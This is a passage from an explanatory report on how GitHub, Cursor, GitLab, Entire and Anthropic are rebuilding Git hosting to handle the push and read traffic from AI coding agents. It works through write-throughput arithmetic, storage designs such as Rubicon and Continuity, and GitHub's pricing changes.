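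GitLab's *GitHub and Azure Migration*, a page meant to win over GitHub's customers, puts Azure's share of GitHub's traffic at 12.5% in March 2026, with a target of 50% by July. The 12.5% may cover all of GitHub's traffic and not just Git, but comparing it with the later figure suggests that Azure took on a much larger share over the spring and summer.

By then, 99.99999% of repositories had a copy in Azure. If GitHub has between 500 million and a billion repositories, only about 50 to 100 had no copy, but those are among the most heavily used on the site.

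The early 2027 completion date that El Español reported is best taken as a goal. It is close to the 18 months in Fedorov's memo, which would end in April 2027. But the memo also called for most of the work to be done within 12 months, and at that point about half of Git traffic was still going to the old data centres. By June 2026, Microsoft had turned to its rival Amazon for extra GitHub capacity, and TechRadar's *Microsoft forced to turn to AWS to boost GitHub cloud capacity* noted that it was unclear whether the 2027 target still held.

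### Ten writes a second

The only reason White and Dye gave for the delay in copying the last repositories was the round-trip time between GitHub's data centres and the Azure region, which is about 25 milliseconds. A person would not notice a single round trip, but a write needs several, and the repository stays locked throughout.

White and Dye did not give an exact number of round trips, at least in ServerNews's summary. In 2017, GitHub counted four: three for the agreement between the servers and one for the lock. At 25 milliseconds per round trip, each write takes 100 milliseconds, so a locked repository can accept at most ten writes a second.

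| Distance between replicas | Round trip | Four round trips | Most writes per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same site (assumed) | 1 ms | 4 ms | 250 |
| GitHub's data centres to Azure Central US | 25 ms | 100 ms | 10 |
| Across the continental United States | 70 ms | 280 ms | between 3 and 4 |

The table includes only message travel time. Servers also need time to check the push and save it to disk, so the real limits are lower, especially at a single site. GitHub's 2017 measurements fit the last row fairly well. Round trips across the country took 60 to 80 milliseconds, and an update took about a third of a second in total.

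Better cables could not remove much of the delay. Light travels through glass fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a signal would take 16 milliseconds to travel 1,600 kilometres and back, even in a perfectly straight line. At four round trips per write, the repository would still be limited to about 15 writes a second. GitHub's extra network capacity doesn't help either, because it lets the network carry more data at once but doesn't deliver each message sooner.

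Cutting the number of trips would help more. With two trips instead of four, the limit would double to 20 writes a second. In 2017, GitHub was already planning to cut the number by using a more advanced way of reaching agreement. If it has since done so, the real limit is higher than 10 writes a second.

A limit of ten writes a second is enough for almost every repository, but not the busiest. GitHub said in a November post, described in IT之家's *GitHub 推出新 Git 存储架构*, that the busiest repositories now peak at tens of writes a second, usually in short bursts.

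Short bursts cause short queues. If 30 writes a second arrive for five seconds, the repository receives 150 and completes 50 in that time. The other 100 take ten more seconds. Programmers might notice the wait, but most would put up with it.

If the same traffic continued for an hour, 72,000 writes would be waiting at the end, and the last one would wait two hours. In reality, programs would give up long before that, and many would try again, adding to the queue. GitHub expects today's bursts to become steady traffic within a year, as more work passes to agents that run around the clock. Daily requests to one repository GitHub cited roughly quadrupled between March and May 2026, and its traffic kept rising steeply afterwards.

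GitHub's reference updates for test merges also need the lock. If each push led to three separate updates of this kind, a limit of ten writes a second would allow only two or three pushes a second, though GitHub reduces the effect by combining some of the updates.

Copying a repository to Azure would add 100 milliseconds to every write. If the repository were already close to its limit, its pushes would queue up, so GitHub kept the busiest repositories out of Azure while it worked on the lock.

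### One queue for each reference

White and Dye's remedy for the lock is a quorum for each reference instead of one for the whole repository. Git requires that once a server has accepted a new position for a branch, everyone who looks at that branch sees the new position or a later one, but it doesn't require any particular order between changes to different branches.

Suppose ten agents are working on the calendar program, each on its own branch, and all push at once. If the repository has one lock and each write takes 100 milliseconds, the last agent waits one second. If each branch has its own queue, the ten writes can travel to Azure and back at the same time, and all could finish in little more than 100 milliseconds. One write has to wait for another only if both change the same reference.

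GitHub's internal tests showed three to four times as many writes per second when the writes went to different references, and each write took less time. In the example, that would raise the limit from 10 writes a second to between 30 and 40.

The gain is smaller than the example with ten agents might suggest. One likely reason is that the servers still share disks and processors, and they have to read and check every packfile however many queues there are. The tests may also have used less traffic than the new design could handle, but ServerNews's summary doesn't describe how GitHub set them up.

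Part of the older system already suits this change. Spokes gives each replica a checksum, a short code GitHub uses to confirm that all the copies match. In the 2017 version, Spokes computed a hash for each reference and its position, then combined the hashes using exclusive-or, which gives the same result in any order. If one server updates "fix-february" before "add-holidays" and another does the reverse, both finish with the same checksum.

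Separate queues don't help when many agents push to the same branch. In the example, the main branch would still accept only ten changes a second. That seems to be enough for now, since ten a second is 864,000 a day and Anthropic merged a little over 30,000 changes a day into its main repository in September. Bursts could reach the limit sooner, especially if a team lets its agents push straight to the main branch without pull requests.

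Each write also takes just as long to travel to Azure and back, and Spokes still waits for the slowest healthy replica. Adding replicas to serve more downloads would therefore slow pushes. At three to four times the old limit, the busiest repositories could handle their current peaks but not much more.

White and Dye's post describes per-reference quorums as the way GitHub "will bring over the rest" of the repositories, so that part of the move was still to come on 21 October. The tests are good evidence that the method works under controlled conditions, but the repositories that need it most have unusual traffic and will be a harder test.

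### Object storage in place of more full replicas

Reads and writes also compete for the same machines, even when they have separate queues. A file server sending a large repository to hundreds of test machines has less memory and processor time for checking a push. Since reads outnumber writes by at least a hundred to one in most repositories, GitHub wants to add machines for reading without adding members to the quorum.

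White and Dye described a "virtual write replica", a temporary member of the quorum that saves incoming writes to Azure Blob Storage, Microsoft's object storage service, and doesn't serve reads. Spokes counts it as a replica and confirms a write to the user once object storage has safely saved it.

The virtual write replica also groups writes. Suppose a request to object storage takes 50 milliseconds and a busy repository can make only one request at a time. The repository could store 20 writes a second if it sent each one separately, or 200 if it sent ten in each request. The tenfold gain would be the same for any delay. Only writes to independent references can share a request, so grouping also depends on being able to process branches separately.

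GitHub can then create as many read replicas as a repository needs. Each one copies data from object storage to its own disk and starts answering requests. Read replicas don't vote on new writes, so a slow or distant one doesn't delay pushes. If one fails, GitHub can fill another from object storage instead of copying the repository from a busy server.

The arrangement also reduces maintenance work. The virtual write replica tidies up the packfiles, and the read replicas download the result. With 20 read replicas, this uses more network capacity but far less processor time than having every machine tidy its own packfiles.

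However, read replicas update in the background and can fall slightly behind. Suppose an agent pushes a new test for the calendar program and GitHub starts 12 jobs to run it. If one job fetches the code from a replica that hasn't received the latest commit, that job fails. Cursor describes the same problem with a hundred test machines, three of which can't find the commit. Such failures are especially confusing because they often disappear when someone reruns the job.

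Replicas that may be out of date are good enough for some work, such as a nightly scan of old code. For everything else, GitHub needs each replica to check object storage before it answers and fetch any changes since its last update. This would prevent stale answers but delay every read, and with hundreds of reads for every write, even short delays would add up.

Virtual write replicas don't remove the limit on writes either. Every push still waits for the quorum, whose other members are ordinary file servers with full copies of the repository. White and Dye expect write capacity to be the next bottleneck once GitHub has dealt with reads, and they warn that the way Spokes confirms writes can't support GitHub's growth from one billion repositories to the next billion.

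Spokes requires a group of servers with full copies to agree on each push, but White and Dye argue that only the new positions of the references need that agreement. A system could therefore save the objects straight to durable storage and put only the small reference changes in order. This is much less work, but it still has to happen very quickly. A week after their post, GitHub announced Rubicon, a new storage architecture meant to let thousands of agents push to one repository at once.

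## What is GitHub building instead, and what are other Git hosts doing?

GitHub is building Rubicon, a storage system that keeps the permanent copy of each repository in cloud object storage and uses the servers in front of it as replaceable caches. Cursor runs a system based on the same idea, and GitLab is testing one. The three designs differ most in how they order pushes, which largely determines how many pushes one busy repository can accept. Entire, a young company, mirrors GitHub repositories so that agents can work from its copies.

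### A push and a fetch through Rubicon

GitHub's engineers described Rubicon on 5 November, a week after announcing it at Universe. The system stores a repository's packfiles, which hold nearly all the data, in Azure Blob Storage, and its references and list of current packfiles in a service named Ref-CAS (Nesbitt, *This Week in Source Control*, 2026).

Ref-CAS is a replicated log, meaning several servers keep the same ordered record of changes. A change counts once a quorum of them has recorded it. Ref-CAS updates references by compare-and-swap, which replaces a value only if it still matches what the sender expects.

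When the programmer pushes the corrected spelling of "February" on the branch "fix-february", the push still arrives at Spokes. Spokes passes it to one of a small group of "virtual replicas", machines whose disks hold only temporary copies. The chosen machine builds an index of the packfile, so that Git can find objects in it, and uploads the packfile to Blob Storage. It then sends Ref-CAS a single transaction that moves "fix-february" to the new commit only if the branch still points to the old one. The push succeeds once a quorum has recorded the move.

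If the machine crashes after the upload but before the transaction, the branch stays where it was and the programmer can push again. The unused packfile remains in Blob Storage, where it takes up some space but does no harm.

Two agents that push to different branches don't wait for each other. Only pushes to the same branch compete.

A test machine now fetches the branch. Spokes may send the request to a different virtual replica that hasn't yet received the correction. Before answering, that replica sends Ref-CAS the version number of its cached references. If the references have changed since that version, Ref-CAS includes them in its reply, and the replica can download any packfiles it lacks from Blob Storage. The test machine therefore gets the corrected spelling whichever replica it reaches.

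If nothing has changed, Ref-CAS can leave the references out of its reply. This can make the reply much smaller, because some repositories have millions of references. Nesbitt notes that GitLab's own repository has over 15 million.

Separate machines do the clean-up. Each one takes a lease (a temporary exclusive claim) on some of a repository's packfiles and merges them into larger ones. Before publishing the result, it checks that the new packfiles contain exactly the same objects as the old ones. Under Spokes, every file server does this work itself while also handling pushes and downloads.

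GitHub first tried to manage without a special service for references. One prototype saved each push to a log in object storage and used a single file as the log's index. Every push had to update that file, and the prototype reached its limit in the mid-hundreds of writes a second. A second prototype spread the references over several files. It could accept more writes, but every read had to check every file. With ten files and 900 reads for each push, that would mean 9,000 checks per push.

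### What the test figures mean

In GitHub's internal tests, one repository accepted 7,200 pushes a second from 5,000 agents. That is more than five times the September average for all of GitHub, which was about 1,290 pushes a second.

The busiest real repositories peak at tens of writes a second. If one peaks at 50, the test figure of 7,200 a second is 144 times as high. If its writes grew 4.9-fold a year, as pushes across GitHub did in the past year, it would reach that figure in about three years. If they quadrupled every two months, as daily requests to one repository did in the spring of 2026, it would take about seven months. Growth that fast is unlikely to last, but it helps explain why GitHub is aiming so far above current traffic.

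Each agent in the test also pushed about once every 0.7 seconds. If 5,000 agents each pushed once a minute, they would produce only about 83 pushes a second. That is still too many for a repository whose replicas are split between GitHub's data centres and Azure, even if per-reference queues raise its limit to 30 or 40 writes a second. A project with 5,000 agents would therefore need something like Rubicon, though it wouldn't need to handle anything close to 7,200 pushes a second.

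The published accounts of the test leave out most of its conditions, including the size of the pushes, the number of reads and the length of the test. Human Coders News' *GitHub présente Rubicon, sa nouvelle architecture de stockage Git pour les agents* (2026) describes read latency (the delay before a reader gets an answer) as low, and IT之家 describes it as very low, but neither gives a number.

The two headline figures limit the average time a push could have taken, if each agent waited for one push to finish before starting the next. In that case, at most 5,000 pushes were in progress at any moment. The system completed 7,200 a second, so the average push took at most 5,000 ÷ 7,200, or 0.69 seconds. The average was lower if the agents paused between pushes, but the slowest pushes could have taken much longer.

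A test lasting only a few seconds could miss a backlog in clean-up. If each push leaves one packfile, 7,200 pushes a second leave 432,000 packfiles a minute. The clean-up machines have to merge them just as fast, or every fetch will have to search more files.

It also matters whether the agents used separate branches, because Rubicon lets thousands of agents save their work at the same time, but changes to a project's main branch still have to go in one at a time.

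GitHub also said at Universe that the new design would multiply performance by 35. El Español mentions greater read capacity separately, so the figure presumably refers to writes, but it gives no baseline. If the 35-fold gain comes from the same test as the 7,200 pushes, the baseline was about 206 a second. That is far above the ten writes a second possible across the distance to Azure, but close to the 250 that Spokes could handle in theory with all its replicas at one site. GitHub may therefore have compared Rubicon with Spokes under good conditions, which would be a fair test. This is a guess, and the two figures may be unrelated.

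Rubicon is in a limited private preview, and GitHub plans to widen access gradually from early 2027. GitHub has not yet published results from the preview, so all the figures describe simulated demand rather than customers' work.

### Cursor's log

Cursor's system, Continuity, stores the code for Origin, the company's new Git host. In the article describing Continuity, Cursor's Vicent Martí agrees with much of Spokes' design, especially its use of fast local disks and its requirement that all copies stay in sync.

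An earlier experiment at Google suggests why storing whole repositories on local disks works better than the alternatives. Engineers there stored each Git object separately in a distributed database. Everyday operations worked well enough, but Git has to send data as packfiles, and cloning (downloading a whole repository) became so slow that they abandoned the design. Rubicon, Continuity and GitLab's system all store packfiles.

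Martí's main criticism of Spokes is that its replicas are the only authoritative record. A database has to track which machines hold each repository and store an up-to-date checksum for every copy. If most copies of a repository become corrupted, the repository can't accept pushes, so engineers have to find and repair damaged copies quickly.

Cursor moved the authoritative record into a write-ahead log, a list of changes that a system saves before it treats them as final. The log is stored in S3, Amazon's object storage service. When the programmer pushes the February correction, a server writes the packfile to its own disk while uploading it to S3. The server prepares the branch update on its local copy, then adds an entry to the log's index that points to the upload. The push becomes visible only after that entry is added. The server can also save several pushes together, so a busy repository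 doesn't need a separate S3 request for each one.

Any server can accept a push. If two servers try to change the index at the same time, compare-and-swap lets one succeed, and the other has to retry. To avoid this, Cursor normally sends all of a repository's pushes to one server. A formula chooses that server using the repository's ID and the list of healthy machines. If the server fails, the next one on the list rebuilds the repository from the log and takes over. Because every machine can work out the same list, Cursor doesn't need a database of repository locations.

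Before answering a read, a server checks S3 for a newer version of the index. If there is one, the server catches up first; otherwise, it answers in less than 10 milliseconds on average.

These checks keep servers from returning outdated data, but they make every read depend on the central record. If S3 were unreachable, Cursor's servers couldn't confirm that their copies were current, and Rubicon would have the same problem if Ref-CAS failed. With Spokes, by contrast, people can still read a repository when it can't accept pushes. The Azure outage of October 2025 gave GitHub reason to worry about such dependencies.

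Continuity is well suited to repositories that agents create and soon abandon. A small repository needs one local copy instead of several, and an idle one needs none, because a server can delete its copy and rebuild it when somebody next fetches the code. Large repositories can have hundreds of copies. In tests with up to 100, read capacity rose in proportion to the number of copies, and pushes didn't slow down. Only the main server merges packfiles, and the others download the result.

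A repository on standard S3 storage can take up to 120 pushes a second. Cursor reached more than 300 with a faster kind of S3 storage that keeps data in a single availability zone. At that point, the main limit was how fast Git could merge the packfiles.

Continuity closely resembles GitHub's first prototype, since both save pushes to a log in object storage with a single index. That prototype reached its limit in the mid-hundreds of pushes a second, so Cursor may not get much further without changing the index. But Cursor's 300 pushes a second is already several times the peak of GitHub's busiest repositories, and Cursor reaches it without running anything like Ref-CAS.

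Rubicon's basic split between packfiles and references isn't new either. Martí points out that Azure DevOps, Microsoft's other code host, already keeps packfiles in object storage and references in a relational database.

### GitLab's numbered versions

GitLab ties each repository's work to one server, and its largest servers have reached their limits. Cloning GitLab's own main repository takes 4 to 6 gigabytes of server memory, which limits how many people and machines can clone it at once, however fast the processor is. Praefect, an earlier system for spreading the work, needed every server to take part in each write. Servers that fell behind often couldn't catch up, and GitLab now regards Praefect as a failed design.

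In June 2026, GitLab's engineers proposed keeping the only authoritative copy of each repository in object storage. Every version of a repository would have a manifest, a file listing that version's packfiles and reference files. A numbered entry, called a generation, would identify the current manifest.

Each push creates the next generation. Suppose ten agents push to different branches of the calendar program at once, all starting from the same generation. Only one push can create the next generation, so the other nine agents check that nobody else has changed their branches, combine their updates with the new generation and try again. If they all keep retrying together, completing the ten pushes takes 55 attempts (10 + 9 + 8 and so on down to 1).

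Rubicon avoids these collisions because its pushes compete only when they update the same reference, and Cursor avoids most of them by sending pushes to one server. GitLab could reduce them in a similar way because its planned router would keep each repository's requests on a few servers. The engineers prioritized reads because most repositories receive far more reads than writes.

To handle a read, a server looks up the newest generation and uses it for the whole request, so a push partway through doesn't give the reader a mixture of old and new files. Local disks hold only caches, so losing a server slows responses but doesn't lose any code.

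The clean-up method is designed to keep those caches useful. Merging packfiles makes searches faster but also produces new files that other servers have to download. GitLab would therefore stop merging a packfile once it reached a certain size, such as 1 gigabyte. The smaller packfiles would form a series in which each is at most half the size of the next, so together they could take up no more than 2 gigabytes (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on). For a size limit T and a ratio r between neighbouring files, the maximum is Tr/(r − 1).

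The June proposal supports this 2-gigabyte figure as the maximum download only for a server that already has a newer version and needs an older one, because such a server has all the large, finished packfiles. GitLab's *Git was built for humans* (2026) applies the same maximum to any server that needs the latest version. But a server that has been offline for a week may have missed several of those packfiles, and a new server has none, so both could need to download much more than 2 gigabytes.

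Deleting old files needs care too, because an agent may push a change that reuses a file just as the clean-up process is about to remove it. GitLab's solution takes two runs. The first lists the unused files, and the second deletes those whose identifying tags haven't changed. If a push needs one of these files, the server first changes the file's tag, which blocks the deletion.

GitLab called the June document a proposal, "not yet a committed design", and divided the work into four stages. The first two introduce the new formats for references and objects, the third moves the authoritative data to object storage, and the fourth spreads each repository over a cluster of servers. GitLab's work log, *Next Gen Git*, describes engineers setting up machines and scripts for benchmarks. By 26 August, GitLab had a version in private beta with the same separation of storage and computing.

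The proposal describes several risks. Individual requests may take longer because each one starts with a lookup in object storage. Servers with empty caches may respond slowly, and the storage provider may limit the number of requests. Early benchmarks were supposed to show how serious these problems are.

### Entire's mirrors

Entire, a company founded by former GitHub chief executive Thomas Dohmke, lets developers mirror a GitHub repository with one click while the original stays on GitHub. Agents can then use the mirror without hitting GitHub's request limits, according to vc.ru's *Бывший гендиректор GitHub запустил проект Entire*. The network is available in the United States, the European Union and Australia, so teams can also fetch code from a closer location.

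Mirrors mainly reduce GitHub's read traffic. If 300 test machines download the calendar program from Entire, GitHub doesn't have to serve those downloads. Finished changes still have to reach GitHub if the team keeps its main version there.

The relief could be considerable. vc.ru, citing ZDNET, reports that people and programs download repositories from GitHub 10 trillion times a year. That is about 27 billion downloads a day, or around 240 for every push at September's daily rate, which is within GitHub's range of 100 to 1,000 reads per write.

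A mirror can fall behind the original, though, and tests can fail as they would with any out-of-date copy. Entire was still in beta when vc.ru described it. The company planned to release its code and let people create repositories directly on its network. Those repositories would not be mirrors, so Entire would have to solve the same problems with pushes as other Git hosts.

### The designs side by side

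| | Rubicon | Continuity | GitLab's proposal | Entire's mirrors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritative copy | Azure Blob Storage and Ref-CAS | log in S3 | object storage | GitHub |
| Order of pushes | separate for each reference | one sequence per repository | one sequence per repository, with retries | – |
| How reads stay current | version check with Ref-CAS | version check with S3 | lookup of the newest generation | depends on how quickly the mirror updates |
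| If a server fails | another fills its cache | another rebuilds the copy from the log | another fills its cache | the original is still on GitHub |
| Status in 2026 | limited private preview | in production | private beta | beta |

Continuity is the furthest along of the three storage systems, but Cursor hasn't run it at close to GitHub's size. GitHub's Spokes has worked for about 13 years and holds hundreds of millions of repositories. GitHub also has to move those repositories while people are using them, whereas Cursor could start with an empty host.

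### Why the throughput figures don't form a ranking

vc.ru writes that Entire's network handles more traffic than GitLab or Cursor's Origin. The available figures don't support a comparison like that.

| System | Published figure | Pushes per second | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubicon | 7,200 a second | 7,200 | one repository, 5,000 agents |
| Entire | about 2.1 million an hour | about 580 | apparently the whole network |
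| Continuity, single-zone S3 | more than 300 a second | over 300 | one repository |
| Continuity, standard S3 | up to 120 a second | 120 | one repository |

Cursor put its whole load on a single repository, which is much harder than spreading pushes across a network. A network can reach 580 pushes a second with 580 repositories that each receive one push a second, so Entire's total isn't directly comparable with Cursor's, though it looks higher. Some vendors don't count pushes. The title of Rickard's article about a rival Git server, for example, gives 4.7 million commits an hour.

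The same Continuity software was at least two and a half times as fast on single-zone storage, where a disaster in that zone could destroy the data. Cursor's tests also included the work of merging packfiles and copying them to other servers. A test that measured pushes without that work would make a system look faster than it would be after an hour of heavy use.

GitLab's August article offers a sensible standard for judging these numbers. A test should resemble the expected workload, with many independent agents reading and writing the same repositories over a sustained period. The program that generates the traffic must not be the bottleneck, and the results should include the full range of delays. GitLab calls its own early results "ceilings, not guarantees".

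GitHub's test is hard to judge by that standard because the number of reads and the range of delays are missing, though it clearly involved many agents on one repository. At 900 reads per push, 7,200 pushes a second would produce about 6.5 million reads a second, and Ref-CAS would have to check the version for each. Rubicon may be able to handle that with enough replicas, but a test with few reads wouldn't show it.

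### Sending less

Projects can also reduce the traffic itself. When some customers and its own engineers had trouble pushing to very large repositories, GitHub (2021) helped customers combine pushes and drop those their automated processes didn't need. Repositories then locked less often, but an unusual number of pushes still failed, so GitHub spent several months improving the storage software.

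That experience suggests that batching helps but isn't enough for the busiest projects. Batching also works best when nobody needs the intermediate steps right away. If one agent is waiting for another's half-finished code, holding back the push delays them both.

Agents can instead save their unfinished work somewhere other than the central host. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, offers a service called Artifacts for this. In *Artifacts*, Mulroy, Carey and Silverlock suggest giving every agent session its own repository, or making 10,000 copies of a project from the same starting point. An agent could copy the calendar program from GitHub, save its work 40 times on Cloudflare and push the finished feature to GitHub once. GitHub would then run its follow-up jobs and the project's tests once instead of 40 times.

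Even with this saving, Cloudflare still has to store the 40 versions. Artifacts, in open beta since 1 October 2026, also limits repositories created since 29 September to 1 gigabyte, according to Cloudflare's *Changelog* (2026). That is plenty for a small program, but many of the companies with the worst congestion have far larger repositories.

Because reads far outnumber writes, reducing downloads may save more than reducing pushes. An agent often clones a whole repository and searches its history to find out who last changed a single file. GitLab's new system would let the agent request only that information from the server. Agents could also request several files at once or a summary of the differences between two versions. GitHub plans something similar after Rubicon's launch, including ways to read files directly from the server and to commit changes to several files in one step.

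Anthropic has taken this approach further than anyone else described here by giving up Git for its main repository. Its replacement, Scion, is designed for machines that are always online. @IT's *1年以内に他社も「もうGitは限界」 1日3万マージに激増のAnthropicが明かす「AIエージェント規模」開発インフラ構築の裏側* explains that the server handles commits and merges, and machines download only the files they read. Many jobs don't need a local copy.

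Scion also records less for each change. It stores only the list of changed files, with pointers to their contents, instead of creating new folder listings as Git does.

Anthropic says Scion needs about one two-hundredth of the processors and memory that its old network of Git mirrors used. Getting the code for a test now takes seconds instead of minutes, and CI needs 25% less processor capacity. These are Anthropic's own figures for one exceptionally busy repository, but the savings are so large that downloading unnecessary code must have been a big part of the problem.

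Few others can copy Scion because it depends on Anthropic's internal tools for reviewing and testing code, and the company doesn't recommend it as a general replacement for Git. Scion also doesn't solve merging. With thousands of changes arriving in parallel, Anthropic found that a merge queue that locks the whole repository didn't work. It now relies heavily on tests that run after a merge and before release, and Claude repairs the resulting conflicts.

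### Keeping every step

Sending less to GitHub can mean keeping fewer of an agent's intermediate steps, which help programmers find mistakes. An agent may make a mistake on the 13th of 40 steps and build the rest of a feature on top of it. If it saved every step, a programmer can find the faulty one in at most six tests by testing the middle version, discarding the half that can't contain the mistake, and repeating. If it saved only the finished feature, the programmer has to search through the whole change.

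The instructions can be as useful as the code. If the agent deletes the calendar program's holiday list, the commit shows the deletion but not whether somebody asked for it. Entire stores the prompts, the model's replies and the resulting changes for each session, so people can check what an agent did. Mulroy and colleagues think Git suits this kind of record well, because it can store many small pieces of data and return to any earlier state.

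Cursor logs every push and every reorganisation of a repository's packfiles, so engineers can reconstruct any past state of the repository and trace damage caused by a bug in Git. The log doesn't include steps that an agent never pushed, or the agent's reasons for taking them.

A complete record creates problems beyond storage. Prompts can contain passwords or customers' details, which a team may not want in a history that many people can copy. Abandoned work also builds up. GitLab's proposal assumes that servers will no longer delete unreachable objects by default, so a failed experiment could stay in storage long after the agent removed its branch. Reviewers who already struggle with the number of pull requests won't read 40 snapshots for each one.

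The best compromise is probably to record every step in the agent's own repository and send only the finished change to the main one, with a link between them. Reviewers would read one change, GitHub would process one push, and anyone investigating a fault later could follow the link. The link works only while somebody keeps the agent's repository, so a team would have to decide how long to keep it. GitLab's proposal would similarly let administrators set how long old versions of a repository remain available.

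## Who pays for the extra capacity?

GitHub pays for the new machines and probably recovers only part of the cost from the people whose agents use them. It charges for AI models and for tests on its own machines, but not for pushes. DonanımHaber notes that GitHub's business relies mainly on per-user subscriptions. A developer can add ten agents from other companies without buying another GitHub subscription, so GitHub's traffic can grow much faster than its revenue.

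### What has a price

| Service | How GitHub charges |
|---|---|
| Storing ordinary repositories | no charge by size, though GitHub sets size limits |
| Pushes and fetches | no charge per operation |
| API requests | free up to an hourly limit |
| Actions on GitHub's standard machines | free for public projects; by the minute for private ones, after a free allowance |
| Actions on customers' own machines | free |
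| Copilot | by the amount of AI processing |

GitHub's *Repository limits* recommends at most six pushes a minute and 15 reads a second for one repository. The busiest repositories receive tens of writes a second, so the push figure is more a guideline than an enforced limit.

Limits on API requests matter more in practice. Programs use GitHub's API to read or change information, for example to check whether tests have passed. An installed app gets at least 5,000 requests an hour, or 15,000 on the Enterprise Cloud plan, according to GitHub's *Rate limits for the REST API*. Outside Enterprise Cloud, the allowance grows with the number of users and repositories, so it can rise when a company hires people but not when it only starts more agents. If 20 agents share 5,000 requests an hour equally, each gets 250, but an agent that checks its tests every ten seconds needs 360.

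Other companies' products depend on the same allowance. Buildkite, which sells a testing service that competes with Actions, now warns customers when their GitHub allowance runs out. Its changelog entry *See when GitHub rate limits delay CI status updates* explains that a build may have finished before its result appears on the pull request.

### One developer and twenty agents

Suppose the programmer working on the calendar program pushes three times a day, while a colleague runs 20 agents that each push 40 times a day. Both have one subscription and work 22 days a month on private projects, and every push starts one five-minute test. The table uses $0.008 a minute, the price GitHub's *Actions runner pricing* lists for one kind of two-core Windows machine.

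| Per month | Programmer | Colleague with 20 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pushes | 66 | 17,600 |
| Storage operations, at 900 per push | about 59,000 | about 15.8 million |
| Test minutes | 330 | 88,000 |
| Charge for pushes | $0 | $0 |
| Charge for tests on GitHub's machines | $2.64 | $704 |
| Charge for tests on their own machines | $0 | $0 |

Free minutes would lower the testing charges. An allowance of 2,000 minutes, for example, would cover all of the programmer's tests but only about 2% of the colleague's.

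The colleague pushes 267 times as often. If the tests run on GitHub's machines, the bill rises proportionally, so GitHub earns something from the extra work. If the tests run on other machines, GitHub earns nothing beyond the subscription but still has to store, copy and process every push. The recommended push limit wouldn't prevent this, because 800 pushes over an eight-hour day is fewer than two a minute.

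PHP Boy Scout's *I blamed the agents for my rate limit* (2026) describes a developer who ran 20 agent sessions on one free GitLab account and kept hitting a rate limit. The developer first blamed the agents, but traced the problem and found they weren't the cause, so it would be a mistake to blame every overload on agents.

The colleague also has to pay for the AI models behind the agents. That money goes to GitHub if the agents run on Copilot, and to companies such as Anthropic or OpenAI if they run on Claude Code or Codex. Either way, the payment covers AI processing but not the storage or server time that the resulting pushes need.

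### The changes in prices

Since December 2025, GitHub has changed how it charges for AI models, but the only hosting price change to take effect was a cut.

| Date | Change | What the customer pays for |
|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2025 | GitHub proposes $0.002 a minute for Actions on customers' own machines, from 1 March 2026 | hosting |
| By 18 December 2025 | GitHub postpones that charge | hosting |
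| 1 January 2026 | GitHub cuts the price of its own Actions machines by up to 39% | hosting |
| 1 June 2026 | Copilot starts charging by use, at one cent per AI credit | AI models |
| 1 October 2026 | Business customers who use a card or PayPal start paying for Copilot seats upfront | AI models |
| 28 October 2026 | GitHub opens Copilot to Enterprise customers without a separate subscription | AI models |

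The proposed Actions charge came closest to making heavy users pay for hosting. GitHub (2025) said that 96% of customers would see no change in their bills and that 85% of the remaining 4% would pay less. The other 0.6% of customers would pay more, with a median increase of about $13.

The largest users would have paid much more than the median. One machine running jobs nonstop for 30 days would have cost $86.40, and a company with 500 such machines would have paid $43,200 a month. The colleague with 20 agents would have paid up to $176.

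Developers objected to paying for software that ran on their own equipment, according to Techzine's *GitHub bends to criticism and delays paid self-hosting of runners*. GitHub postponed the charge within two days but kept the price cut. Customers with private projects therefore pay less per minute on GitHub's machines than they did before the surge, and still pay nothing to run jobs on their own equipment.

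Copilot's prices, by contrast, rose for heavy users. Under the old system, a quick question could cost the same as a coding session of several hours. Mario Rodriguez, GitHub's chief product officer, said the company had absorbed much of the rising cost of running the models and could not keep doing so, according to ITPro's *Everything you need to know about the GitHub Copilot pricing changes*. Techzine's *GitHub fights its AI overhead as Copilot moves to usage-based billing* reports that in April, shortly before announcing usage-based billing, GitHub had paused sign-ups for its Pro, Pro+ and Student plans because of the strain on its infrastructure.

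GitHub's *Usage-based billing for organizations and enterprises* explains that the new charge depends on the model and the number of tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A million output tokens cost about $1.25 from a small OpenAI model and $30 from GPT-5.5, according to Jacobs in *GitHub just switched Copilot to metered billing*.

Subscription prices stayed the same. GitHub charges $19 a month for each Copilot Business user and $39 for each Copilot Enterprise user, and each subscription includes credits worth its monthly price. Over the summer, until 31 August, existing customers got larger monthly allowances of $30 for Business and $70 for Enterprise.

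GitHub's discussion thread about the change drew more than 400 comments and nearly 900 downvotes, according to Tech Times' *GitHub Copilot Billing Switches to Token Costs Today* (2026). Some users forecast that their monthly costs would rise from $29 to $750, or from $50 to $3,000, but the people facing the biggest increases were the most likely to post.

The University of Minnesota offers firmer evidence because it had a month of real bills. After examining its June usage, the university decided it had to control "runaway spend." In July, its *What's New on the UMN Enterprise* (2026) announced a cap of 40,000 credits, or $400, per person per month. That cap equals the credits included with ten Copilot Enterprise subscriptions.

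Careful use can keep the cost down. Jacobs reports that one developer, Henri Kinnunen, spent only 161 credits in a productive day by asking for small, specific changes. Another user spent 5,000 credits on a couple of commits.

The autumn changes made Copilot billing less dependent on individual users. On 27 October, GitHub (2026) began letting automated services use Copilot without a signed-in user, with the bill going to the organisation they act for. The next day, according to The Free Press Journal, it announced that Enterprise customers could use every Copilot feature and pay only for the credits they used. Previously, a company paid at least $19 or $39 a month for each seat, even if the person used only $5 of credits. Under the new terms, it pays $5 for that person.

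GitHub also tightened the rules for some smaller customers. In September, it reopened business sign-ups to people paying by card or PayPal. When it did, GitHub (2026) said it would vet accounts more strictly and require payment for each new seat before its user could start. That reduces the risk that a customer leaves a large AI bill unpaid.

GitHub still doesn't charge for pushes from outside agents. Copilot's code review comes closest to combining the two kinds of charge, since it uses both AI credits and Actions minutes. Cheaper AI could increase the number of pushes GitHub handles for free if developers spend the savings on more agents. GitHub says its new Copilot Fusion system, which chooses among models, roughly halves the average model cost of a task at its highest setting.

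### What the expansion may have cost

GitHub listed the cores, storage and network capacity it had added but gave no price for them, and neither Kumari nor El Español reports one. GitHub's public prices can give a rough upper limit on the cost of the processors.

GitHub charges $0.194 a minute for a 64-core Windows machine on Actions, or about 0.3 cents per core per minute. At that rate, running 4 million cores continuously for a year would cost about $6.4 billion.

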